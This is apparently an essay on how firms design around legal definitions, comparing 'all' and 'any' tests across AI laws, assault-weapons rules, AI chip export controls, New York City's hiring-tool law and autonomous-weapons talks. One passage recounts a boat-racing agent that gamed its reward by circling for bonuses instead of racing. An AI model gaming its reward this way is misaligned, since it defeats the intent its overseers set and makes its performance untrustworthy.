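The contestant in Hardt and colleagues' model wants to enter a category, such as admitted students, while an AI developer usually wants to stay out of one. With a single rule, the mathematics is the same, because "accepted" can stand for "outside the law". Hardt and colleagues' own experiment also involves people trying to stay out of a category. They used 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and assumed that spammers would edit their posts to avoid the label. Spammers can easily change the number of words, but removing a web link often defeats the purpose of the post. A filter that accounted for how hard each feature is to change beat a standard one after even a small amount of gaming, including when the researchers had deliberately made those estimates somewhat wrong.

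To stay out of an "or" definition, a system must fail every criterion, just as a job candidate must pass every round of a hiring process. Failing one criterion is enough to stay out of an "and" definition, which is like having to pass only one round. Research on agents who face several tests is therefore mostly relevant to "or" definitions.

*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares passing all tests at once with passing them one at a time. In its example, an agent has two features, x₁ and x₂, which both start at 0, and the effort of changing them is the straight-line distance moved. The first test requires 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1 and the second requires x₁ ≥ 1. The point that passes both with the least effort is (1, 1), which takes about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the agent can move to (0, 0.25) to pass the first, then to (1, 0.25)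 to pass the second, for a total effort of 1.25. It would then fail the first test, but that test is not repeated. The paper calls this a zig-zag and proves that it can take less effort than passing both tests at once by an arbitrarily large factor.

Zig-zagging saves nothing if all the tests are monotone, meaning that increasing a feature never turns a pass into a fail. Many AI criteria are monotone once the direction is reversed, because less compute, less revenue and fewer users all move a developer further from coverage. The theorem assumes that a change costs nothing to maintain, but in practice staying small is expensive. If officials checked Osprey's autonomy only in June, for example, its developer could add the approver in May and remove it in July.

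*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) discusses similar behavior by banks, which face two conflicting requirements. Extra liquid assets improve a bank's liquidity ratio but lower its leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) because they increase its total assets. European banks report liquidity monthly and leverage at the end of each quarter, and some cut their short-term borrowing just before the quarter ends and expand it again just after. Large US banks report both ratios daily, so they have little opportunity to do this.

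Qiu and Shan also distinguish faking from real improvement. If agents can only fake their features, the best policy is to set tests stricter than the true requirements and give them in a fixed order. If agents can only improve, the best policy is to test for the true requirements all at once. Both results assume that the tester's first priority is to accept no one who is unqualified. An AI law with that priority would have to cover every dangerous system, however many harmless ones it also covered, and few legislatures would accept that. Qiu and Shan find that when agents can do either and faking is easier, they all fake.

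The comparison with law is weakest on the distinction between faking and improving. Hardt and colleagues judge Contestant by its original features, and Cohen and colleagues assume that no manipulation changes who is truly qualified. Both approaches fit a developer who adds an approver to Osprey and otherwise leaves it alone, but not one who makes Osprey safer by removing its ability to break into networks. A regulator should want the shedding cost to be high for criteria that are only proxies for danger, but has no reason to want it high for the danger itself.

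Audits can raise the cost of some ways of avoiding a rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a lender that scores applicants on several features and can audit each one. If costs are linear, an applicant who cheats fakes only the cheapest feature, and auditing that feature raises the cost of faking it by the chance of detection times the loss if caught. In the paper's worked example, honest improvement costs 0.6, faking a report of one's assets costs 0.2, and getting caught costs 2. If audits detect 5% of fakes, the full cost of faking is 0.3 and the applicant fakes. If they detect 40%, it is 1.0 and the applicant improves instead. An AI regulator could deter false compute reports in this way, but audits would not raise the cost of lawfully redesigning a system to avoid a requirement, because there is no lie to detect.

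### Scope, exemptions and categories

A definition is only one of the places where a firm can escape a law. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for ways around the EU's AI Act and sort them into three tiers. They study "avoision", conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Each tactic they include must comply with the letter of the law, defeat its intent, and be economically rational. Whether a tactic is rational depends on how the cost of escape compares with the cost of compliance.

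| Tier | What the firm gains | Possible tactic under the AI Act | Older parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | the Act does not apply | put a human or simple software between the AI and its users | seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals when the EU regulated genetic modification |
| Exemptions | some or all duties disappear | present product development as scientific research, or release a model as "open source" while withholding key parts | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
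| Categories | lighter duties apply | report only benchmarks on which a model looks weak | Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under US environmental rules |

Under the exemptions tier, a developer can escape a rule either by avoiding enough criteria or by qualifying for an exemption, so the escape cost is that of the cheaper route. If Osprey's developer could qualify for a research exemption for $1 million, an "any" test that costs $27 million to escape directly would cost $1 million to escape in practice. Adding alternative criteria would not raise that developer's escape cost while the loose exemption remained.

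In the categories tier, the firm is still covered by the law, so it can only exchange heavier duties for lighter ones. Some of these tactics concern the firm's role. The Act puts most duties on a system's "provider", and a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can become its provider. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might therefore adjust the system through written instructions instead of further training, then claim that it hasn't substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

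Their main example for scope is a "human veneer". The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", among other elements, and its recitals explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A firm could have a person take the system's output as advice and make the formal decision, then argue that the arrangement runs partly on humans and has no real autonomy. The risk may hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on such advice and pass on its errors and biases. Like the approver in the Osprey example, this person is easy to add and removes one element of a conjunctive definition.

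The legal argument for the veneer looks weak, however. The definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, so it seems to cover software that advises a person who then decides. "Varying levels" of autonomy could include low ones. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and might make some of the tactics they describe implausible.

They also acknowledge that they found little documented avoidance of the Act, because it was new and firms were still working out how to respond. Many of the tactics they describe are hypotheses supported by precedents from other fields. The lack of cases by mid-2025 is weak evidence either way, since the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses still don't apply.

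By the estimates they cite, bringing a system into line with the Act may cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. At €400,000, Osprey's developer would comply even under the "all" test, because the cheapest redesign costs $2 million. A firm in that position would be more tempted to change its paperwork, for example by describing a product for schools as a general-purpose model. It would still have a reason to stay within the letter of the law, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

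### When the technology changes and the definition doesn't

The difficulty of avoiding a requirement also changes without any effort by the regulated firm. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the proxies in legal rules diverge from the rules' purposes. The idea comes from AI safety research. In a well-known case, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming that it would have to race well to score them. The agent instead drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

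In the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, Congress required makers of digital copying devices to pay royalties, because it expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes. The law applied only to devices that could copy "digital musical recordings", a term that excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover it, because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. The court recognised that any device could now avoid the law by passing music through a computer first. Less than six years after enactment, avoiding one element of the definition took almost no effort, and it was enough to escape the whole of a very detailed statute.

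US export limits on supercomputers lasted longer, but only because officials kept revising them. They raised the limit from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85 billion by the end of 2000, as ordinary computers caught up. In the late 1990s, buyers also became able to link many permitted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006. Firms can also design around a limit, as Nvidia did when it modified two AI chips to fit later US export rules.

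*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that compute thresholds for AI will follow the same pattern. Computing gets cheaper, so more developers cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are unremarkable by then. Training methods also improve, so models below the threshold become more capable. The cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A fixed threshold can therefore become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

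Drift of this kind can let developers escape an "all" definition through a single outdated criterion, while an "any" definition keeps the protection of its other criteria. Suppose better training methods let Osprey's developer retrain below 10²⁵ operations at almost no cost, instead of $5 million. The escape cost falls from $2 million to almost nothing under the "all" test, from $7 million to about $2 million under the two-of-three test, and from $27 million to about $22 million under the "any" test.

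When a criterion comes to cover too much, "or" works less well than "and". If ordinary office software came to need more than 10²⁵ training operations, the "any" test would cover all of it, while the "all" test would still leave out programs that can't break into networks. But "and" limits this problem only if another criterion still excludes something. In 2011 Nevada defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors *and* satellite positioning to drive itself without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this technically included many new cars with features such as automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and replace it with a more detailed definition.

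## Rifles, AI chips and hiring tools: what happened when one requirement could be avoided

Laws on AI models are so new that there is little record of developers redesigning models to avoid them, but laws on other products have a longer record. US gun makers, the chip designer Nvidia and employers in New York City each faced a definition with at least one requirement they could avoid, and researchers or officials later studied the results.

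### Two features out of five

From September 1994 to September 2004, US federal law banned the manufacture and sale of new "semiautomatic assault weapons". A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and loads the next by itself. The definition, in the United States Code's *18 U.S.C.A. § 921*, covered a semiautomatic rifle if it could accept a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

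- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that sticks out below the firing mechanism
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel made to take one
- a grenade launcher

The law covered rifles that had a detachable magazine and at least two of five listed features. It also covered nine named groups of guns, including the Colt AR-15, and "copies or duplicates" of them, whether or not they met that test.

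Gun makers soon sold versions with features removed. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a report for the US Justice Department, describes several. Colt's Match Target H-Bar was essentially an AR-15 without the bayonet mount, flash hider and threaded barrel, so the pistol grip was its only remaining listed feature. Pistols had their own two-of-five list, and Intratec's TEC-9, the assault weapon most often used in crime, had at least three of the features on it. Intratec's new AB-10 (for "after ban") had no threaded barrel or barrel shroud, but its magazine still attached outside the grip. By the escape-cost formula, a gun with three features must lose two to escape a two-of-five test. Both companies removed two, since the law counted the Colt's flash hider and threaded barrel as one feature.

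The list of named guns did little to stop this. Federal officials mostly applied the phrase "copies or duplicates" to exact copies, and Congress had dropped a ban on "substantial substitutes" from the bill to win more votes for it.

None of the removed features had much to do with how the guns fired. Koper and colleagues thought the most important part of many assault weapons was a magazine holding more than ten rounds. The law banned new magazines of that size separately, but exempted existing ones. There were about 25 million of these in 1995, and importers brought in another 4.7 million by 2000. A buyer of a legal Match Target could fit an old 30-round magazine and have nearly the same weapon as before the ban.

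The Violence Policy Center, which wanted a stricter law, estimated in a 2004 press release, *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons*, that makers had marketed more than a million "post-ban" assault weapons since 1994. That figure shows how widely makers used the design-around. Whether the ban failed depends on what happened to the use of these guns in crime, which the figure doesn't measure.

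### Whether buyers accepted the substitutes

Congress had exempted assault weapons made before the ban, so Koper and colleagues expected any effect to come slowly, as the old guns became scarce, their prices rose and fewer criminals got them. The researchers therefore looked first at prices and production, then at the guns police recovered, then at deaths and injuries. They concentrated on a group of American-made models that accounted for more than 80% of the assault weapons police had reported to federal investigators.

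The debate in Congress weakened the ban. Dealers and collectors expected the guns to become valuable, and in 1994 makers produced more than twice their usual number. Assault rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995, then returned to their old level in 1996. A developer could similarly respond to a proposed AI law by releasing models before it takes effect.

Makers could easily remove the features from both kinds of gun, but rifle and pistol buyers reacted differently to the legal versions. Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51% between 1993–94 and 1996–97, then rose by 156% over the next three years, to about a quarter above even the inflated level of 1993–94. Production of the pistols fell by 80% and then by another 35%, and Intratec went out of business after 1999. Overall handgun production was also falling, though less steeply. Koper and colleagues inferred that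 rifle owners, who mostly wanted the guns for hunting and sport, readily accepted a version with fewer military features, while pistol buyers were harder to satisfy.

Police data from six places show how much this mattered for crime. The table gives the change in assault weapons' share of recovered guns from before the ban to after it.

| Place and later period | Banned models only | Banned models and legal substitutes |
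| --- | --- | --- |
| Baltimore, 1995–2000 | −34% | −29% |
| Miami-Dade, 1995–2000 | −32% | −30% |
| St. Louis, 1995–2003 | −32% | −24% |
| Boston, 2000–2002 | −72% | −60% |
| Milwaukee, murder cases, 1995–1998 | −17% | +2% |
| Anchorage, serious crimes, 1995–2000 | −40% | −40% |

The substitutes offset only part of the decline everywhere except Milwaukee, where the sample contained about 30 assault weapons. Pistols accounted for most of the decline. In Miami-Dade, the share of assault pistols dropped by 40%, while the share of AR-15-type and similar rifles rose by 37%. Some of the additional rifles may have been legal, because police records did not always show whether a rifle was a banned model or a legal one with the same name.

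National figures show a steeper fall but are less reliable. Assault weapons made up 5.4% of the guns that police asked federal investigators to trace in 1992–93, and 1.6% in 2001–02. Over that period, many police forces went from tracing selected guns to tracing every gun. Koper and colleagues describe a force that recovers 100 guns a year, two of them assault weapons. If it traces 20 guns, including one assault weapon, the share is 5%. If it traces all 100, the share is 2%, even though the force recovered the same guns.

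Assault weapons were used in only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, so even a large relative fall in their use had a small effect on gun crime as a whole. Assuming the ban cut this share by 40%, Koper and colleagues estimated that it prevented almost 2,900 murders, robberies and assaults with assault weapons in 2002. But offenders may have committed the same crimes with other guns, and the use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s. The researchers could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence.

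The ban therefore reduced the use of the weapons it covered, even though makers could easily avoid the definition. Two differences make this partial success less likely for a law on AI models. First, customers would probably accept a model trained just below a compute threshold, which puts its developer closer to the rifle makers' position than to Intratec's. Second, guns made before a ban wear out, end up in collections or become expensive, but people can copy a model's published weights for almost nothing, so already released models would not become scarce if an AI law exempted them.

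### An "any" test for imported rifles

Foreign rifles faced a stricter test. In 1989 federal officials barred imports of semiautomatic rifles with *any* one of several military features, including the five on the later list. Koper and colleagues describe rifles that passed because they had none of these features. Some were based on the AK-47 and still accepted its large magazines, but lacked its pistol grip, flash suppressor and bayonet mount. Imports of rifles that took such military magazines rose from 19,147 in 1991 to 191,341 in 1993, then fell to 21,261 in 1994, mainly because of an embargo on guns from China.

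In April 1998 the Clinton administration added one more disqualifying feature, the ability to accept a large magazine made for a military rifle. This barred another 58 models. Police requests to trace rifles of this kind fell 30%, from 1,227 in 1998 to 865 in 2002, while requests for all guns rose 19%. Koper and colleagues tentatively concluded that the change had worked.

Before 1998 the "any" test was weak because every feature on the list was easy to remove. Adding magazine capacity as a criterion with "or" helped because buyers cared about it. If a law on AI models listed several technical details that developers could change without affecting performance, replacing "all" with "any" would help much less than adding one criterion about what the models can do.

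### California's bullet button

California's own assault weapons law also used a one-feature test. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 880* (2016), a bill to amend that law, a semiautomatic rifle of the common centrefire type was an assault weapon if it could accept a detachable magazine and had any one of the specified features. A rifle with three features had to lose only two to become legal under the federal test, but in California it had to lose all three, including the pistol grip, or be changed so that it could no longer accept a detachable magazine.

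California defined a magazine as detachable if a person could readily remove it without taking the firing mechanism apart *or* using a tool. It also counted a bullet as a tool, so makers fitted a small lock, the "bullet button", which the owner could release with the tip of a bullet. A rifle with this lock could keep its pistol grip and other features because its magazine was not legally detachable. Supporters and opponents of gun control agree on why the lock existed. The NRA-PVF, the political arm of the National Rifle Association, described it as extremely common and built to comply with the earlier law.

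The 2016 amendment replaced the requirement that the rifle have a detachable magazine with a requirement that it *not* have a fixed one. It defined a fixed magazine as one that a person cannot remove without taking the firing mechanism apart. The table shows the effect on a rifle with at least one listed feature.

| How the magazine comes out | Earlier law | Amended law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | covered | covered |
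| With a tool, such as a bullet | outside | covered |
| Only by taking the firing mechanism apart | outside | outside |

Magazines that came out with a tool had been neither clearly detachable nor truly fixed, and the amendment extended the law to cover them. People who already owned the newly covered rifles had to register them before January 2018.

A maker could still avoid the amended test by fixing the magazine or removing every listed feature. But California's law separately covered rifles with a fixed magazine holding more than ten rounds, so a maker who fixed the magazine also had to limit it to ten rounds to keep the rifle from being covered.

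Drafters of AI laws could use the same technique where a criterion has a grey area. Suppose a law covers agents that act "without human approval". A developer could avoid it, as in the Osprey example, by adding a person to approve each step. If the law instead covered every agent except those whose actions a person reviews with enough time and information to refuse them, an agent with only token approval would still be covered. However, some developers with reasonable safeguards would have to prove that their review was good enough, and officials would find the quality of human review harder to judge than whether a rifle's magazine can be removed.

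### Export limits on AI chips

Large AI models need thousands of chips to train, and the chips must exchange data constantly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip fell into the main category only if it met both of two requirements:

- a processing performance of at least 4,800, found by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of each operation
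- a rate of data transfer to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

According to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a law firm's summary, the transfer rate is the total in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding its connections to volatile memory.

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, had two products that met both thresholds. Its A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a processing performance of 4,992, and its transfer rate was exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 had more than three times the processing performance and a transfer rate of 900 GB/s. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made versions called the A800 and the H800, which kept the same processing performance but had a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. To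 get the H100 under the processing performance threshold instead, Nvidia would have had to cut its processing performance by about 70%.

| Chip | Processing performance | Transfer rate | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | covered | covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | outside | covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | covered | covered |
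| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | outside | covered |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | outside | outside |

Slower links make it harder to train a large model across many chips, but engineers can compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. When it was released in December 2024, V3 was among the strongest models with openly available weights.

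Using "and" was defensible in 2022, because a limit on transfer rate alone would have covered the chips in network switches, which move a lot of data but do hardly any of the arithmetic that AI needs. For a lower category of chips, the October 2022 rule used "or". Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* gives the two criteria for that category as 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. The A800 was far above both, so the rule still covered it, but the restrictions on this category were much lighter and didn't prevent most sales.

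#### The 2023 thresholds and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the definition. It dropped the transfer rate and introduced "performance density", processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, the official reason was to control chips below the 2022 limits that were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

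The new rule had an upper and a lower category, each with alternative tests. Together they covered a data-centre chip that met any one of these:

- processing performance of at least 4,800
- processing performance of at least 2,400 *and* performance density of at least 1.6
- processing performance of at least 1,600 *and* performance density of at least 3.2

The A800 and H800 met the first test, so their slower links no longer exempted them. Companies might next have tried to sell several small chips that together did the work of a large one, and the density tests addressed this. For example, a chip with a processing performance of 2,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 5 and meets the third test.

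Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. It therefore met none of the 2023 rule's three tests for coverage. To avoid that rule, Nvidia had to cut processing performance to about 15% of the H100's, a far larger reduction than avoiding the 2022 rule had required.

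But the H20 regained the H100's 900 GB/s transfer rate, which was no longer a criterion, and its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model generates text more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running models, which became more important as developers began to improve answers by having models reason for longer. If the 2022 rule had stayed in force and meeting any one of its criteria had been enough, the H20's transfer rate would have brought it within the rule.

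In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate or a combination of the two. That summer, officials agreed to grant licences for the H20. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse applications for some stronger chips and began to consider them case by case. To qualify, a chip needed a processing performance below 21,000 *and* a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, among other conditions. Here "and" makes the rule stricter, as it does in an exemption.

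The chip case resembles the problem of compute thresholds for AI models. Both rely on numbers that serve as proxies for what the technology can do, and engineers can design to those numbers. But the Bureau could change its criteria within a year because it had written them itself, while a legislature may take much longer to change a threshold in a statute. Nvidia also had an unusually strong reason to redesign. An export ban removes the whole market, so almost any redesign that keeps some sales is better than none, and Nvidia could spread the cost over a very large number of chips sold to one country. A developer that trains a few leading models for customers everywhere might prefer to comply, especially if the law requires only documents and tests.

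### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The law covers software only if it draws on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Most software that scores applicants meets the technical criterion, so coverage often depends on what the employer does with the score.

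*Null Compliance*, a study of the law by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), sets out the city's interpretation of "substantially assist or replace". An employer's use of a score, ranking or similar output qualifies if the employer does any one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement

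Meeting any one of these three tests is enough for a tool to be covered, but an employer can avoid all three with one change to its procedure. Suppose an employer gives a software score 45% of the weight, an interview 45% and references 10%. If the score never overrules anyone, the law doesn't cover the tool, because the score weighs no more than the interview. If another employer gives the same software 20% and ten other criteria 8% each, its tool is covered, although the score has less than half as much weight. Either employer could change whether its tool is covered without changing the software, and applicants can't see the weights.

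To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit or a notice. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

| Employers | Number checked | Published audits | Published notices |
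| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues could not establish from these numbers that any employer had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might use it in a way that fell outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. It might also be waiting for an auditor, or have put the audit where the students did not find it. Employers could also send notices to applicants by email or post, and the students could not see these because they did not apply for jobs. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are required to.

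Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' letters, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This suggests that many employers relied on the law's definition, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to do so. The employers that replied may differ from those that didn't, and the sample leaned towards professional jobs because most of it came from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

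Employers had a strong reason to read the definition narrowly. The maximum fine was $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing bias could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 80%. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fell below it, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. The published results may therefore overstate how fair the tools are.

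Some of the avoidance may have been good for applicants. One employer said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York, and others may have given scores less weight to stay outside the definition. If the aim is to limit the influence of untested software, that counts as success. But outsiders can't tell an employer that has reduced its reliance on a score from one that has only changed its written procedure.

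#### What the city's enforcement missed

Weak enforcement may also explain the low numbers. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the December 2025 audit, reports that the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

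The 32 companies had all published something, so these errors reflect how well employers carried out their duties, not how many wrongly treated themselves as outside the law. A better hotline would not solve the problem of scope either, because an applicant who can't see how much weight a score carries has little basis for a complaint. The city department agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations more often, where appropriate, and these could show how an employer uses a score in practice.

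Wright and colleagues propose changing the definition to cover any system that produces a simple score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. This would remove the requirement that employers can most easily avoid, and the same software would have the same legal status wherever it is used. It would also cover employers that barely look at the scores.

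An AI law that covered models only when customers used them in a certain way would have a similar problem, because regulators and the public couldn't see most of that use. Training compute is an easier criterion to apply, because a law can require developers to report it. Where a law depends on use, a registration duty like the one in the EU's AI Act at least gives regulators a list of the providers that say they are exempt. New York's employers had no such duty, so an employer that decided the law did not apply could publish nothing.

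## Definitions of autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, known in the UN talks as lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules and decides by consensus, so any member state can block a definition that would cover weapons it owns or wants to build. Unlike gun makers and Nvidia, which had to work around definitions that others had written, these states are writing the rule they would have to obey, so the easiest way for them to avoid it is to ask for one more requirement in the draft.

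### China's five characteristics

China proposed one of the narrowest tests. It listed five characteristics of LAWS in a 2018 position paper. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses much the same five to describe a smaller group, "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill
- autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task
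- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started
- indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target
- evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected

According to the paper, weapons with "all of the five characteristics" clearly carry significant humanitarian risks, and states could agree on a treaty to ban them.

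*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes several weapons that often come up in the talks. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, has been in service since 1980 and can find, track and shoot at a target without operator input. The Harpy, built by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area looking for a target. It compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones and attacks any match without asking for confirmation. The table compares these weapons and two simpler ones with China's list. Some entries are judgement calls because the paper defines its terms only briefly.

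| Weapon | Lethal | Autonomous | Can't be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple anti-personnel mine | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | yes | after launch | often | no | no |
| Harpy | yes | after launch | possibly | no | no |
| Phalanx | yes | once switched on | no | no | no |

None of these weapons meets all five criteria. The mine comes closest, but it contains no AI and already has its own protocol. Requiring only four of the five would therefore cover old-fashioned mines but still exclude the Harpy and the Phalanx.

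The case that people cite most often as a fully autonomous attack comes from a UN panel, which reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if this is accurate, it doesn't establish that the weapon carried out the whole process of developing and approving targets by itself. It is even further from showing that the weapon could expand its own abilities.

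Critics of the Chinese test say that it describes a nearly empty class, and this seems right for planned weapons as well as existing ones. No government is publicly known to be planning a weapon with all five characteristics, and it's hard to see why one would. A weapon that attacks regardless of the target may attack the army that launched it. An army would want a way to stop such a weapon, so it would benefit from avoiding the third characteristic, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once launched. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate attack, also adds little to the case for a new treaty, since the laws of war already prohibit the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons. A ban would go further by prohibiting their development, but few states are likely to want to develop them.

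China's two categories also leave a gap between them. In the 2022 paper, an "acceptable" autonomous weapon must always be under human control, be open to suspension by people at any time and comply with the basic principles of the laws of war. This test is also conjunctive. A loitering munition that distinguishes radars from other objects but can't be called back after launch fits neither category. It isn't unacceptable, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves, and it isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. China proposes to ban unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, which leaves no rule for the weapons in between, the subject of most of the argument.

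#### China's reasons and an ambiguous phrase

China gives several reasons for keeping the discussion narrow. The convention isn't meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. The technology also has civilian uses, so a wider discussion would bring in more disagreements and make any result less likely. Autonomy in one part of an attack doesn't necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, and autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern. General prohibitions could therefore weaken legitimate defence and even hinder peaceful use of the technology. The paper's model is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before armies had used such weapons on any scale.

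These are fair arguments for banning a small class, but they do little to support banning this one. More than one country was developing blinding lasers, so states gave something up by banning them. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for example, would also avoid most of the problems China mentions, and would cover weapons that somebody might build.

The paper also leaves unclear how strict the test is. It states that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that a weapon must have all five and perhaps others, which would shrink the class further. Or the five could be examples, so that a weapon might be unacceptable for a reason not on the list. Under the paper's next paragraph, having all five is enough for a possible ban, which counts against requiring a sixth. But that paragraph doesn't state that all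 five are necessary, so four might be enough. Until this is settled, China can support a ban without indicating which weapons, if any, it would give up.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a meeting of the treaty's members that November, keeps to general principles and doesn't mention the five characteristics. In September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations, China welcomed a consensus report that describes LAWS far more broadly. China may not have changed its mind, because the 2022 paper used the five characteristics to decide what to ban, while the report's description only sets out what the talks are about.

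### Identify, select and engage

Most other proposals describe what a weapon does between launch and impact, using the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage", which means attack. In 2019 the expert group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. An August 2024 draft used "and" instead of "or", but also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", which could have included much ordinary military software. In November 2024 the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed the wording to a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target".

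States argued over that "and/or" on 3 March 2025. The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript rather than an official record, contains the main speeches. Israel, Singapore and South Korea wanted the definition to require all three functions. Israel argued that a system that only identifies targets isn't a weapon, and that identifying and engaging together weren't enough either. For decades, people have launched homing missiles at specific targets, which the missiles then locate by a signal. Israel said these missiles identify and engage targets but raise no real issue of autonomy. It therefore proposed deleting "or", and adding "independently" before "identify" and "then" before "engage".

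The International Committee of the Red Cross, which takes part in the talks as an observer, wanted to keep "or" before "identify". It used "identify" differently, to mean deciding on a general target profile or a list of potential targets, which people can do long before an attack. It used "select" to mean matching a particular person or object against that profile. If the definition required a weapon to do all three things itself, it would exclude a weapon that selected its own targets merely because people had decided what type of target it should look for. The Red Cross asked the supporters of "and" which systems they wanted to exclude.

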